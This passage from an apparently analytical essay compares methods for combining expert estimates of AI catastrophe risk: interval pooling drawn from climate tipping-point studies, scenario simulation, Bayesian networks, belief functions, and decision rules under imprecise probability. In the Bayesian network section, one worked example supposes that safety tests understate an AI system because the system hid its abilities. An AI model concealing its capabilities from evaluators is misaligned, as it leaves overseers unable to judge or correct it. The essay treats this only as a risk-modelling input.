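Other researchers have questioned the averaging. Basili and Crudu (2021), in *Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points*, pooled the same intervals by a different rule and still found relatively large probabilities. Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, objects that averaging gives a theory more weight just because more experts hold it. Ha-Duong instead sorts experts into schools of thought and assumes only that at least one school is right. The paper applies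 this method, using belief functions, to 16 experts' estimates of climate sensitivity. The method is extremely cautious. If one school's belief in a catastrophe is 0.02 and another's is 0.4, the combined belief is their product, 0.008, so it would greatly reduce lower bounds like those in the table.

The interaction factors have stayed in use the longest. *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026) reuses them in a model of nine climate systems instead of questioning experts again. Each system is either intact or degraded, and the degraded ones change the others' probabilities of collapse. The paper takes the strength of each interaction from a more recent literature review, which had changed some of the experts' answers. The effect of Greenland's melting on West Antarctica, for example, went from strong to moderate. The paper also leaves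 out two interactions because neither their strength nor their direction was known.

In the model, interactions can change the risk to a single system by up to 30%, though their net effect on total risk is fairly weak. Most interactions make collapse more likely, but a few strong ones, which come from the failure of the Atlantic circulation, offset much of that increase. "Total risk" here means the expected number of degraded systems, not the probability that at least one degrades.

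Interactions affect those two totals differently. In the example of A and B, suppose that 0.3 is the probability of B if A doesn't happen, and that A doubles it. B's overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the expected number of events rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The probability of at least one event stays at 0.44, because A can affect B only once A has happened. If 0.3 is instead B's overall probability, with A's effect included, and A still raises it to 0.6, the probability of at least one event falls to 0.38. So an analyst who collects interaction factors must also ask whether each pathway estimate already includes the effects of the others.

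Bara and colleagues warn that one missing interaction could substantially change the results for an individual system. They also consider the reliability of expert elicitation limited when it does not explicitly include model results or historical observations.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for an AI panel is that experts can be very unsure about every event and still give an informative lower bound for the total. But the climate panel did so only when enough of its lower bounds for individual events were well above zero. Under low warming most of them were not, and the lower bound for the total with open weights was zero. If half or more of an AI panel gives a lower bound of zero for every pathway, the same method will also produce zero.

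The study doesn't help with the upper bound, because five wide intervals will nearly always allow a total close to 1, and ten AI pathways would be worse. Kriegler and colleagues derived their total from the separate events. An AI analyst would do better to also ask directly about "no catastrophe".

Climate experts also had clearer outcomes to judge and better ways to check their judgements. An expert can picture the Greenland ice sheet gone, but "loss of control" has no such agreed end state. Researchers can also check judgements about ice sheets and currents against physical models and records of past climates. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* ran a model with 11,000 combinations of parameters for every temperature path and counted the runs in which at least one of four systems tipped. The models have serious gaps, and the resulting percentage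 depends on how the researchers sampled the parameters, but researchers have no comparable physics for modelling AI catastrophes even this well.

The biggest difference is probably temperature. *Imprecise probabilities of triggering tipping points in the earth system* (Kriegler and Hall, 2006) takes the probability of each level of warming under a given policy from a climate model, and the probability of tipping at that level from experts. Suppose a policy leaves a 50% chance of low warming, 40% of medium and 10% of high. The lower bound on the probability of at least one tipping event is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.26 with equal weights, or 0.12 with open weights. A government can see how a stricter policy would change the result without questioning the experts again.

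Temperature also provides a check on the answers. All but one of the experts gave bounds that never fell as warming increased, as one would expect if they understood the questions. Because warming drives all five events, asking about one level at a time also removes much of the dependence between them.

AI has no variable as good as temperature for this purpose. An analyst could ask for estimates at three levels of capability, but more capable systems may also help defenders, so the bounds need not rise with capability. In the earlier example, the five pathways were independent once the analyst knew whether safety methods work on advanced AI, but that can't be measured the way temperature can.

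This makes the wording of questions about interactions more important for AI than it was for the climate. In that example, no pathway causes another, but learning that one has led to catastrophe raises the probability of each of the others from 5% to 49%, because it is strong evidence that safety methods don't work. An expert who thinks only about causes and effects would answer that nothing changes. An analyst who took that to mean the pathways are independent would calculate a total more than twice the true one. She should therefore ask, "If you learned that this catastrophe had happened, what would you now think about the other?", and tell the expert to consider what the catastrophe would be evidence of as well as what it would cause.

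## Choosing between belief functions and precise probability models

The climate panel kept its experts' bounds as bounds. People who model AI risk also tend to ask experts for ranges, but then turn each range into an ordinary probability distribution that a computer can multiply and add. These models are precise in the sense that they give every event a single probability, however vague the inputs were.

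### Simulating scenarios

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind from the research organisation SaferAI. It splits a field such as cybercrime into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. For each scenario, the analyst first assumes that attackers don't use AI and estimates how many there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Experts then judge how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

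For each figure, an expert gives a best guess and bounds, as in the IDEA protocol, and her confidence that the true value lies between the bounds. The analyst fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded range, to these answers. A computer then draws a value from each curve and calculates the damage many times, which produces a distribution for the scenario's expected annual damage.

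The shape of the curve affects the result. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a form of the Beta distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

If the curve runs from 10 to 200 attackers and peaks at 20, the mean is 48. Suppose that with AI the curve runs from 15 to 40 and peaks at 25. The most likely number of attackers has risen, but the mean has fallen to 26.

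Something similar seems to have happened in practice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. Access to the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them and lowered it in two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases to the estimators thinking that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, and to their often giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the skewed ones for attacks without it.

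Those estimators were a language model playing five different experts, and it assessed all nine scenarios. Nine human experts assessed only one, ransomware attacks on small companies. On that scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times the model's. A gap that large probably matters more than the choice of how to represent the uncertainty.

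The method accounts for some dependence because every value in a given draw comes from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one step stays pessimistic about the next. Ignoring that link would tend to make the estimated chance of the whole attack too low, as with the four-step attack described earlier. But the method treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent unless they share a step, and it ignores the likelihood that more attackers will try once success becomes easier.

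Engineers can account for routes that nobody has modelled by adding a "leak" term, the probability that the event happens some other way. If three independent routes have probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5%, the total is 9.7%, and a leak of 2% raises it to 11.5%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and don't claim to have covered every route. They also give no total across scenarios. They write that decision-makers would ideally want one, but that making scenarios detailed enough to estimate meant giving up breadth.

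### Bayesian networks for thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling the threshold itself with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Every variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of the variables pointing to it. The last variable could be the level of risk, with states such as "low" and "intolerable", and the network gives a probability for each state.

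Their example is phishing, where variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters determine whether an employee opens a malicious message. Some of the data exists. In one test they cite, an automated AI system got 54% of its targets to click, the same rate as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. But the published network is a sketch and gives no probability of crossing a threshold.

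A precise model can record how much evidence lies behind a figure. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose two experts both say 10%, but one estimate is weighted as 10 cases and the other as 1,000. Then 10 real cases come in, and 5 are successful attacks. The first estimate rises to (1 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 30%, and the second only to (100 + 5)/(1,000 + 10) = 10.4%. So the model can represent the difference between ignorance and knowledge, but a reader who sees only the two 10% figures can't tell which has more evidence behind it.

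Networks are at their best with common causes. One that Murray and colleagues expect to dominate is the chance that tests understate what AI systems can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system hid its abilities. Suppose that each of ten pathways has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe if the tests are right and a 5% chance if they are not, and that the pathways are otherwise independent. If there is a 20% chance that the tests are wrong, the total is

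0.8 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 15.7%.

Just over half of that comes from the case where the tests are wrong. If investigators then find a hidden ability, and such a find is three times as likely when the tests are wrong as when they are right, the probability that the tests are wrong rises from 20% to 43%. That change updates the estimates for all ten pathways and raises the total to 22.7%.

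The tables can get very large, though. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders reacting to each other. And the result leaves out any pathway that nobody has drawn.

### Averaging over several models

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues reports an emerging consensus that the field will need several models. One way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted past events. Weather forecasters have used it to get well-calibrated probabilities.

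Suppose one model puts the total risk at 2% and another puts it at 30%. With equal weights, the average is 16%. If the first model had assigned last year's incidents three times the probability that the second did, the weights would become 75% and 25%, and the average would fall to 9%. There are no past AI catastrophes to set the weights, so they have to come from smaller incidents or from judgement. Smaller incidents may be a poor guide, because a model that predicts phishing well may be no use for predicting loss of control.

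An average of 16% also hides that neither model gives a figure close to 16%. The workshop paper treats such disagreement as useful because it shows which assumptions matter most. An analyst should therefore publish the separate totals alongside the average. The average also omits any pathway that every model leaves out.

| Method | Ignorance | Dependence | Missing pathway | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
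| Scenario simulation | Width of the fitted curve | Shared steps and benchmark scores | Left out unless there is a leak term | Damage for each scenario |
| Bayesian network | Weight behind each probability | Arrows from common causes | Left out unless someone adds a variable | Probability of crossing a threshold |
| Model averaging | Spread between models | Whatever each model includes | Left out if all the models omit it | One weighted figure |
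| Belief function | Mass on sets of outcomes | Not needed between disjoint outcomes, but needed between sources | Mass on "other or no catastrophe" | An interval |

### Ten pathways between 0 and 0.2

Suppose there are ten pathways, and all anyone knows about each is that its probability lies between 0 and 0.2. A modeller who needs a distribution might choose a uniform one, which treats every value in the range as equally likely and has a mean of 0.1. The sum of the ten probabilities, which is the expected number of pathways that lead to catastrophe, then has a mean of 1.

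If the modeller also draws the ten values independently, high draws mostly cancel low ones. Each value has a standard deviation of 0.058, so the sum has a standard deviation of 0.058 × √10 = 0.18. About 90% of the simulated sums fall between 0.7 and 1.3, although the ranges alone allow any sum from 0 to 2.

The last column of this table assumes that the catastrophes are independent once their probabilities are fixed:

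| What the analyst knows | Expected number of pathways that lead to catastrophe | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability is uniform, and the errors are unrelated | 0.7 to 1.3 (90% range) | 52% to 76% (90% range) |
| Each probability is uniform, and all ten are equal | 0.1 to 1.9 (90% range) | 10% to 88% (90% range) |
| Only the ranges | 0 to 2 | 0 to 89% |

The narrow result is justified if the analyst has good reason to think the errors are unrelated, for example because ten teams used different data and methods and their past errors weren't correlated. She also needs a reason to assume a uniform distribution. If all ten estimates depend on the same unknown, such as whether safety methods will work on advanced AI, the middle row is closer to the truth. If she knows only the ranges, the last row is the result she can justify. If the catastrophes might also depend on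 one another, the upper limit in that row rises from 89% to 100%.

A uniform distribution isn't a neutral choice, because the estimate it gives depends on how the analyst divides up a pathway. Suppose a pathway's probability lies between 0 and 0.2. A uniform distribution over that range has a mean of 0.1. The analyst then splits the pathway into an attempt, with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and success given an attempt, with a probability between 0 and 1. If she puts independent uniform distributions on the two steps, the pathway's mean probability falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, although she has learned nothing new about it. The interval for the pathway is still 0 to 0.2.

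### The case for precise models

Risk analysts know how to build and check precise models. Forecasters can score single probabilities with standard rules, but scoring intervals is much harder. Definite predictions can also be useful when they fail. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders know they need to review it.

Breaking a risk into many definite numbers also lets experts challenge them one at a time. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but it would be hard to run a similar check on a single overall figure for the risk of catastrophe.

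They grant that Dempster-Shafer belief functions represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but say they didn't use them because calculating with them and comparing models can be computationally demanding. That objection is fair for a detailed model of a cyberattack with dozens of variables, but weak for a total over ten pathways, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

### The case for belief functions

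The main argument for belief functions is that they don't require the analyst to make up a distribution. An expert might be 80% confident that a probability lies between 0 and 0.2. SaferAI's method would fit a curve to her answers and her best guess. A belief function can instead put a mass of 0.8 on the range from 0 to 0.2 and the other 0.2 on the range from 0 to 1. The expected probability then lies between 0 and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, which is a wide interval but is based only on what she said.

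*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) describes similar roles for the two approaches in the wider field. Kutej and Rass collected about 370 candidate publications and sorted the methods into five families: probabilistic, evidence-based and fuzzy, qualitative, graphical, and hybrid. Probabilistic methods predominate because they are quantitatively rigorous. Evidence-based methods, which include belief functions, are particularly suited to uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. But in many fields, few of these approaches are used in routine risk management.

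The review focuses on methods that risk managers commonly use, so its five families of methods exclude imprecise probability and probability bounds. We therefore can't use it to judge whether belief functions do better than plain intervals. It also treats ignorance as a separate category, in which nobody can state even a plausible range. Pathways that no one has thought of may belong in that category.

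### Confidence in safety cases

Some developers now write safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have proposed putting a probability on each claim in the argument and combining those probabilities. But Murray and colleagues note that the main claim can be strong only if every supporting claim is extremely strong, and that simple ways of combining claims often assume that the claims are independent.

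Suppose the argument needs 20 claims to hold, and each has a probability of 99%. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and each claim would need a probability of about 99.95% to reach 99% overall. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

In the precise model, the missing 18% is the probability that at least one claim is false. With belief functions, if the 1% gap in each claim is only doubt about the evidence and the sources are independent, the belief that all the claims hold is 82% and its plausibility is 100%. Pearl objects that belief measures what the evidence proves rather than what is true. That objection has less force here, since a safety case is supposed to prove something. But the belief that some claim is false would be zero, which a hurried reader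 could wrongly find reassuring. The calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful if one team ran all the tests.

### What has been tried on AI

Very little of this has been applied to AI risk. Lohn's brief uses belief functions to combine experts' judgments on a single yes-or-no question, whether there will be a catastrophe, but doesn't combine pathways. Murray and colleagues considered the approach but chose Bayesian networks. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, including Lohn, gives fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as examples of possible structures for a risk model, but not belief functions.

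Precise probability models are ahead of belief functions, but their numbers make the lead look larger than it is. SaferAI's nine scenarios all concern cyberattacks, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on the results without further validation.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by building a Bayesian network for the parts she understands and using intervals where she would otherwise have to invent a number. Researchers call this a credal network. In the example with faulty tests, suppose she knows only that the chance of the tests being wrong is between 0 and 50%. Running the network at both ends of that range, with the common cause still included, gives a total between 9.6% and 24.8%.

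A precise probability model is probably the best starting point for most pathway estimates, because it keeps the link between pathways and shows readers which input makes the total uncertain. Belief functions are worth the extra work when an important piece of evidence points to a group of pathways and nobody can say how to divide it among them. If the evidence can be divided, or if there is enough data to estimate a distribution, a precise model is simpler and easier to check.

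## Reporting the total and acting on it

Either kind of model produces a total, and the analyst has to explain it to people who will never open the model. "8% to 48%" tells a minister very little by itself. He can't see which evidence holds up the lower end, or whether the upper end covers pathways that nobody listed. For the two-pathway example with shared evidence, which gave the interval [0.08, 0.48], a short report could look like this:

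| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one AI catastrophe above the agreed threshold within the stated period |
| Lower bound | 0.08: 0.03 from evidence about single pathways, 0.05 from evidence that doesn't show which pathway comes first |
| Upper bound | 0.48: the evidence for "no catastrophe" is 0.52 |
| Undecided | 0.40 |
| Dependence | No assumption about the pathways, since only one can be first; independent sources |
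| Left out | No "other pathway" outcome, so the upper bound holds only if the 0.52 also counts against unlisted pathways |
| Meaning | Bounds on a probability |

Readers can then dispute one entry without rejecting the rest. Someone who finds the shared evidence unconvincing can move its 0.05 to ignorance, which reduces the lower bound to 0.03 and leaves the upper bound unchanged. Someone who trusts only half the evidence for safety gets an upper bound of 0.74 and the same lower bound.

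If the analyst used Dempster's rule to combine conflicting expert estimates, she should state in the last row that her figures may not be bounds on a probability, and nobody should use them to calculate the expected losses below.

The report also needs a list of assumptions that somebody keeps up to date. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted each assumption recorded with its evidence and a level of confidence. They generally agreed that real changes, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update, not only scheduled reviews. They also supported sharing the broad findings widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. An analyst can publish both bounds and the kind of evidence behind them without describing how to carry out an attack.

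### Which bound suits which decision

To show that a risk is below a safety threshold, the analyst needs the upper bound. An upper bound of 48% is enough if the threshold is 50%. If the threshold is 10%, a lower bound of 8% doesn't show that the risk is below it, because the evidence is consistent with a risk as high as 48%.

She needs the lower bound to show that action is already warranted. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 5%, a lower bound of 8% is enough to justify it, even if people disagree about the rest of the interval.

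Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that setting or enforcing thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while lower-bound or directional estimates may be adequate for deciding which mitigations to prioritise. They consider models that cover only some scenarios less suited to setting thresholds or giving assurance of safety. A lower bound can also show that action is warranted if it exceeds the probability above which a measure is worth taking, though Jackson and colleagues don't make this point.

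Lower bounds can mislead about priorities, though. In the example, the lower bound is 0.02 for an attack and 0.01 for loss of control, which makes an attack look twice as likely. But if the shared 0.05 belongs entirely to loss of control, the probability of loss of control is 0.06 and that of an attack is still 0.02.

A 10% limit falls inside the interval, so a developer who had to prove that the risk was below 10% would fail, and so would a regulator who had to prove that it was above 10%. Whoever sets a threshold therefore needs to specify whether it applies to the lower or the upper bound.

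### A safeguard that costs 10

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, and a safeguard costs 10 and halves the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is p without the safeguard, the expected loss is 100p without it and 10 + 50p with it. The two are equal at p = 0.2, and above that the expected loss is lower with the safeguard.

For p between 0.08 and 0.48, the expected loss is 8 to 48 without the safeguard and 14 to 34 with it. Because 0.2 lies inside the interval, the answer depends on the decision rule:

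| Rule | Without the safeguard | With it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: smallest maximum loss | 48 | 34 | Buy |
| Minimax regret: smallest maximum regret | 14 | 6 | Buy |
| Best-case: smallest minimum loss | 8 | 14 | Don't buy |
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted | Either |
| E-admissibility | Permitted | Permitted | Either |

Regret is the extra loss from choosing the wrong option. If a minister doesn't buy, his regret is greatest at p = 0.48, where he loses 48 instead of 34, a regret of 14. If he buys, it is greatest at p = 0.08, where he loses 14 instead of 8, a regret of 6. So if he would otherwise buy, a study that reveals the true probability is worth at most 6 to him.

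Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defines the other rules in the table, among others. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative beats it at every probability in the interval. E-admissibility permits an option only if it is the best of all the options at one or more of those probabilities. The two rules agree when there are only two options, but can differ when there are three. For example, a partial safeguard that costs 6 and cuts the risk by a quarter has an expected loss of 6 + 75p. It beats the full safeguard when p is below 0.16 and beats doing nothing when p is above 0.24, so maximality permits it. But it is not the best of the three at any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out.

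Minimax regret is probably the easiest rule for a public body to defend here, because it uses both bounds and shows the loss from being wrong in either direction. Worst-case choice does not use the lower bound, 0.08. With two options like these, minimax regret means acting as if the probability were the midpoint, 0.28. However, adding another option can change its ranking of the existing ones, even if nobody chooses the new one.

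What happens if the minister uses the summed bounds, 0.03 and 0.93, instead? If he treats 0.03 as the probability, he won't buy (3 against 11.5). If he treats 0.93 as the probability, he will (93 against 56.5). But he would reach the same two answers from 0.08 and 0.48, and every rule in the table also gives the same verdict on [0.03, 0.93]. At this price the mistake is harmless. At other prices it isn't:

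| Cost of safeguard | Pays if p is above | Correct interval, [0.08, 0.48] | What changes with [0.03, 0.93] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | Every rule: buy | Best-case: don't buy; maximality and E-admissibility: either |
| 20 | 0.40 | Minimax regret: don't buy | Minimax regret: buy |
| 30 | 0.60 | Every rule: don't buy | Worst-case: buy; maximality and E-admissibility: either |

At a cost of 3, the correct lower bound is enough to justify the safeguard, but the summed lower bound is not, because it leaves out the shared 0.05. At a cost of 30, counting the ignorance twice would lead someone who chooses by the worst case to buy the safeguard, though it saves at most 24. For this safeguard, the summed bounds change at least one verdict at any cost between 1.5 and 4 or between 14 and 46.5.

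Comparing only the ranges of losses can hide the better option. Suppose a safeguard costs 3, and the expected loss is 8 to 48 without it and 7 to 27 with it. The safeguard is better at every probability in the interval, but a rule called interval dominance permits either choice because the ranges overlap. The analyst should compare the options at the same probability before she looks at the extremes.

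### Turning down a sure gain

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that no acceptable rule tells people how to act on probability intervals. He imagines that you know you will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both bets gains you $5 whatever the weather.

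Someone with a precise probability of rain takes bet A if that probability is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. If her probability is instead the interval from 10% to 80%, a permissive rule such as maximality makes each bet optional, so she may refuse both and miss the sure $5 from taking them together. Elga finds that absurd, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who doesn't.

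Two teams working on AI pathways could make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence shows that either an attack or a loss of control will happen, but not which. Each team can pay 10 for a safeguard that prevents 25 of damage from its own pathway. Belief in each pathway is 0 and its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so each team may decline. If both decline, the damage is 25, but both safeguards would have cost 20. Only someone responsible for the total has grounds to buy both, because belief in "one or the other" is 1.

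Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to act on the midpoint of the interval, but that sets an exact price for every bet, and the interval was used because the evidence is too vague to justify exact prices. (The same objection applies to minimax regret in the safeguard example, where it recommends buying at any price below exactly 14.) Another is to judge the two refusals as a sequence and forbid the sequence. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Her possible gains and losses from bet B are the same whether or not she has already refused bet A, so he sees no reason why refusing B should be irrational only if she has refused A.

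That reply is less persuasive for a government, which can approve both safeguards in one budget and never face the second choice separately. A ministry could also publish the interval [0.08, 0.48] but use 0.28 in all its budget decisions, which would stop it from refusing both halves of a sure gain. Lennertz argues in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that someone with an imprecise belief can accept a precise probability for the purpose of acting.

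Worst-case choice also avoids the problem, as long as you look ahead. If you refuse A, you will then refuse B, because B alone has an expected loss of $7.50 at the worst probability, and you will end up with nothing. If you accept A, you will then accept B, because that guarantees you $5. So you accept both. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule this way in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Chandler proves that the point holds for any interval if you are certain that you will stay rational, keep the same beliefs and remember what you chose.

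The permissive rules still allow you to refuse both bets under those conditions. In defense of these rules, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that Elga's argument would show that any two goods are comparable, which is hard to believe.

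### When new evidence widens the interval

Evidence sometimes widens a probability interval instead of narrowing it, which philosophers call dilation. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability that the marble is black is exactly 1/2. Once you learn which urn the coin picked, that probability becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever urn it was.

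The same could happen with an AI safeguard. Suppose a regulator will choose between two monitoring systems by tossing a coin. One works and the other doesn't, but nobody knows which. The probability of catastrophe is 0.1 with the working system and 0.5 with the other, so before the toss the probability is exactly 0.3. After the regulator announces its choice, the probability is the interval [0.1, 0.5].

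This can make a worst-case chooser avoid information. Suppose the extra safeguard costs 20, so that it is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.4. Before the announcement she doesn't buy, and her expected loss is 30. After it, her worst-case expected loss is 50 without the safeguard and 45 with it, so she buys. But she can work out beforehand that buying would give her an expected loss of 20 + 50 × 0.3 = 35, so she would pay up to 5 not to hear the announcement. This never happens with a precise probability, because, as I. J. Good proved in 1967, free evidence can't make a decision worse in expectation for someone who maximises expected value.

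Bradley and Steele respond by preferring a permissive rule, which sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. However, people who follow a permissive rule may pass up Elga's $5. Under worst-case choice they would collect the $5, but they might have to pay to avoid free evidence.

How bad dilation is depends on what the interval means. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), note that if the interval approximates a true probability, a result that is sure to widen it defeats the purpose of inference. If its ends are betting prices, a wider interval just keeps you out of the bet, which isn't incoherent. The 0.3 was also less well supported than it looked, because it came from the symmetry of the coin toss and not from knowledge of either system. The analyst should mention this in the row on what sets each bound, because a minister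 who sees "exactly 30%" will assume that somebody has studied the systems.

### When the upper bound is near 1

With an interval such as [0.08, 1], maximality permits almost anything, which critics call paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that one of the reasons for using intervals was to represent options as incomparable. Incomparable options aren't equally good, because if they were, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Cutting the safeguard's price from 10 to 9 lowers the break-even probability only from 0.2 to 0.18, which is still inside the interval, so both options remain permitted.

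That is a fair reply about belief, but it doesn't help a minister who has to decide by a deadline. When a rule permits either acting or not acting, the usual result is that nothing is done. The minister needs a second rule for such cases, and should announce it before seeing the estimates.

Some decisions are still possible when the upper bound is 1. If the lower bound is 0.08, any safeguard that halves the risk and costs less than 4% of the loss from a catastrophe is worth its cost at every probability in the interval.

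Worst-case choice has the opposite problem. If the upper bound is 1, someone using it will buy any such safeguard that costs less than 50, however weak the evidence for a catastrophe is. A newly invented threat also has an upper bound of 1, because nobody has gathered evidence against it. With ten invented threats, each with a safeguard that costs 40, they would spend 400. So worst-case choice makes sense only when somebody has looked for evidence against the catastrophe and the upper bound reflects what they found.

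An interval of exactly [0, 1] may also never shrink. If the analyst updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' theorem, a distribution that starts at 0 or 1 stays there, and those in between still cover the whole range. By contrast, evidence ten times as likely if there will be no catastrophe cuts an upper bound of 0.9 to 0.47. Walley accepted that complete ignorance persists under this kind of updating, but observed that starting points close to it can still give reasonable results. Belief functions avoid the problem if the new evidence comes as masses, because combining total ignorance with a new source by Dempster's rule gives the masses of that source.

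### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probabilities that go into the sum. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, a theory or personal judgement. They argue that forecasters have only judgement to go on for human extinction through AI, because it resembles no past case and no theory predicts it the way physics predicts asteroid impacts. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among forecasting specialists was 0.38%.

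Track records can't show whose estimates to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Detecting this flaw would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They add that a government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a guess doesn't count as a reason.

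Intervals partly address this by replacing a falsely exact number with a range. Stating the evidence behind each bound also gives the kind of explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor want to accompany forecasts. A forecaster who never goes below 1% does less harm with intervals, because an upper bound of 1% is still correct, though loose, if the true probability is one in a million.

However, a lower bound of 1% would be wrong, and the error would be just as hard to detect. The lower bound is the one that can show that action is warranted, so the objection still mostly applies to the number a government would rely on. In the safeguard example, the 0.08 rests mainly on somebody's judgement that 0.05 of the evidence establishes a catastrophe by one pathway or the other, and writing that judgement as a mass doesn't make it more reliable.

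The objection is weaker for smaller catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with extinction, and cyberattacks that cause a billion dollars of damage have much closer precedents.

They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This is close to requiring that a safeguard be worth its cost at every probability in the interval, with the lower bound set to zero. A safeguard that costs 10 would pass if it also prevented ordinary losses of 10, such as those from everyday hacking, but one with no side benefits would fail however little it cost.

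The real disagreement is over whether zero is the right lower bound. If a minister took the experts' middle range, 0.25% to 12%, as bounds, a safeguard that halves a loss of 100 would be worth buying at any price below 0.125 and not worth buying above 6. Between those prices, the estimates don't settle the matter. Below 0.125, he would have a case for buying the safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor's test would reject, but that case would be only as reliable as the experts' 0.25%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader commented under their essay, that is hard to state with confidence if nobody can estimate the risk.
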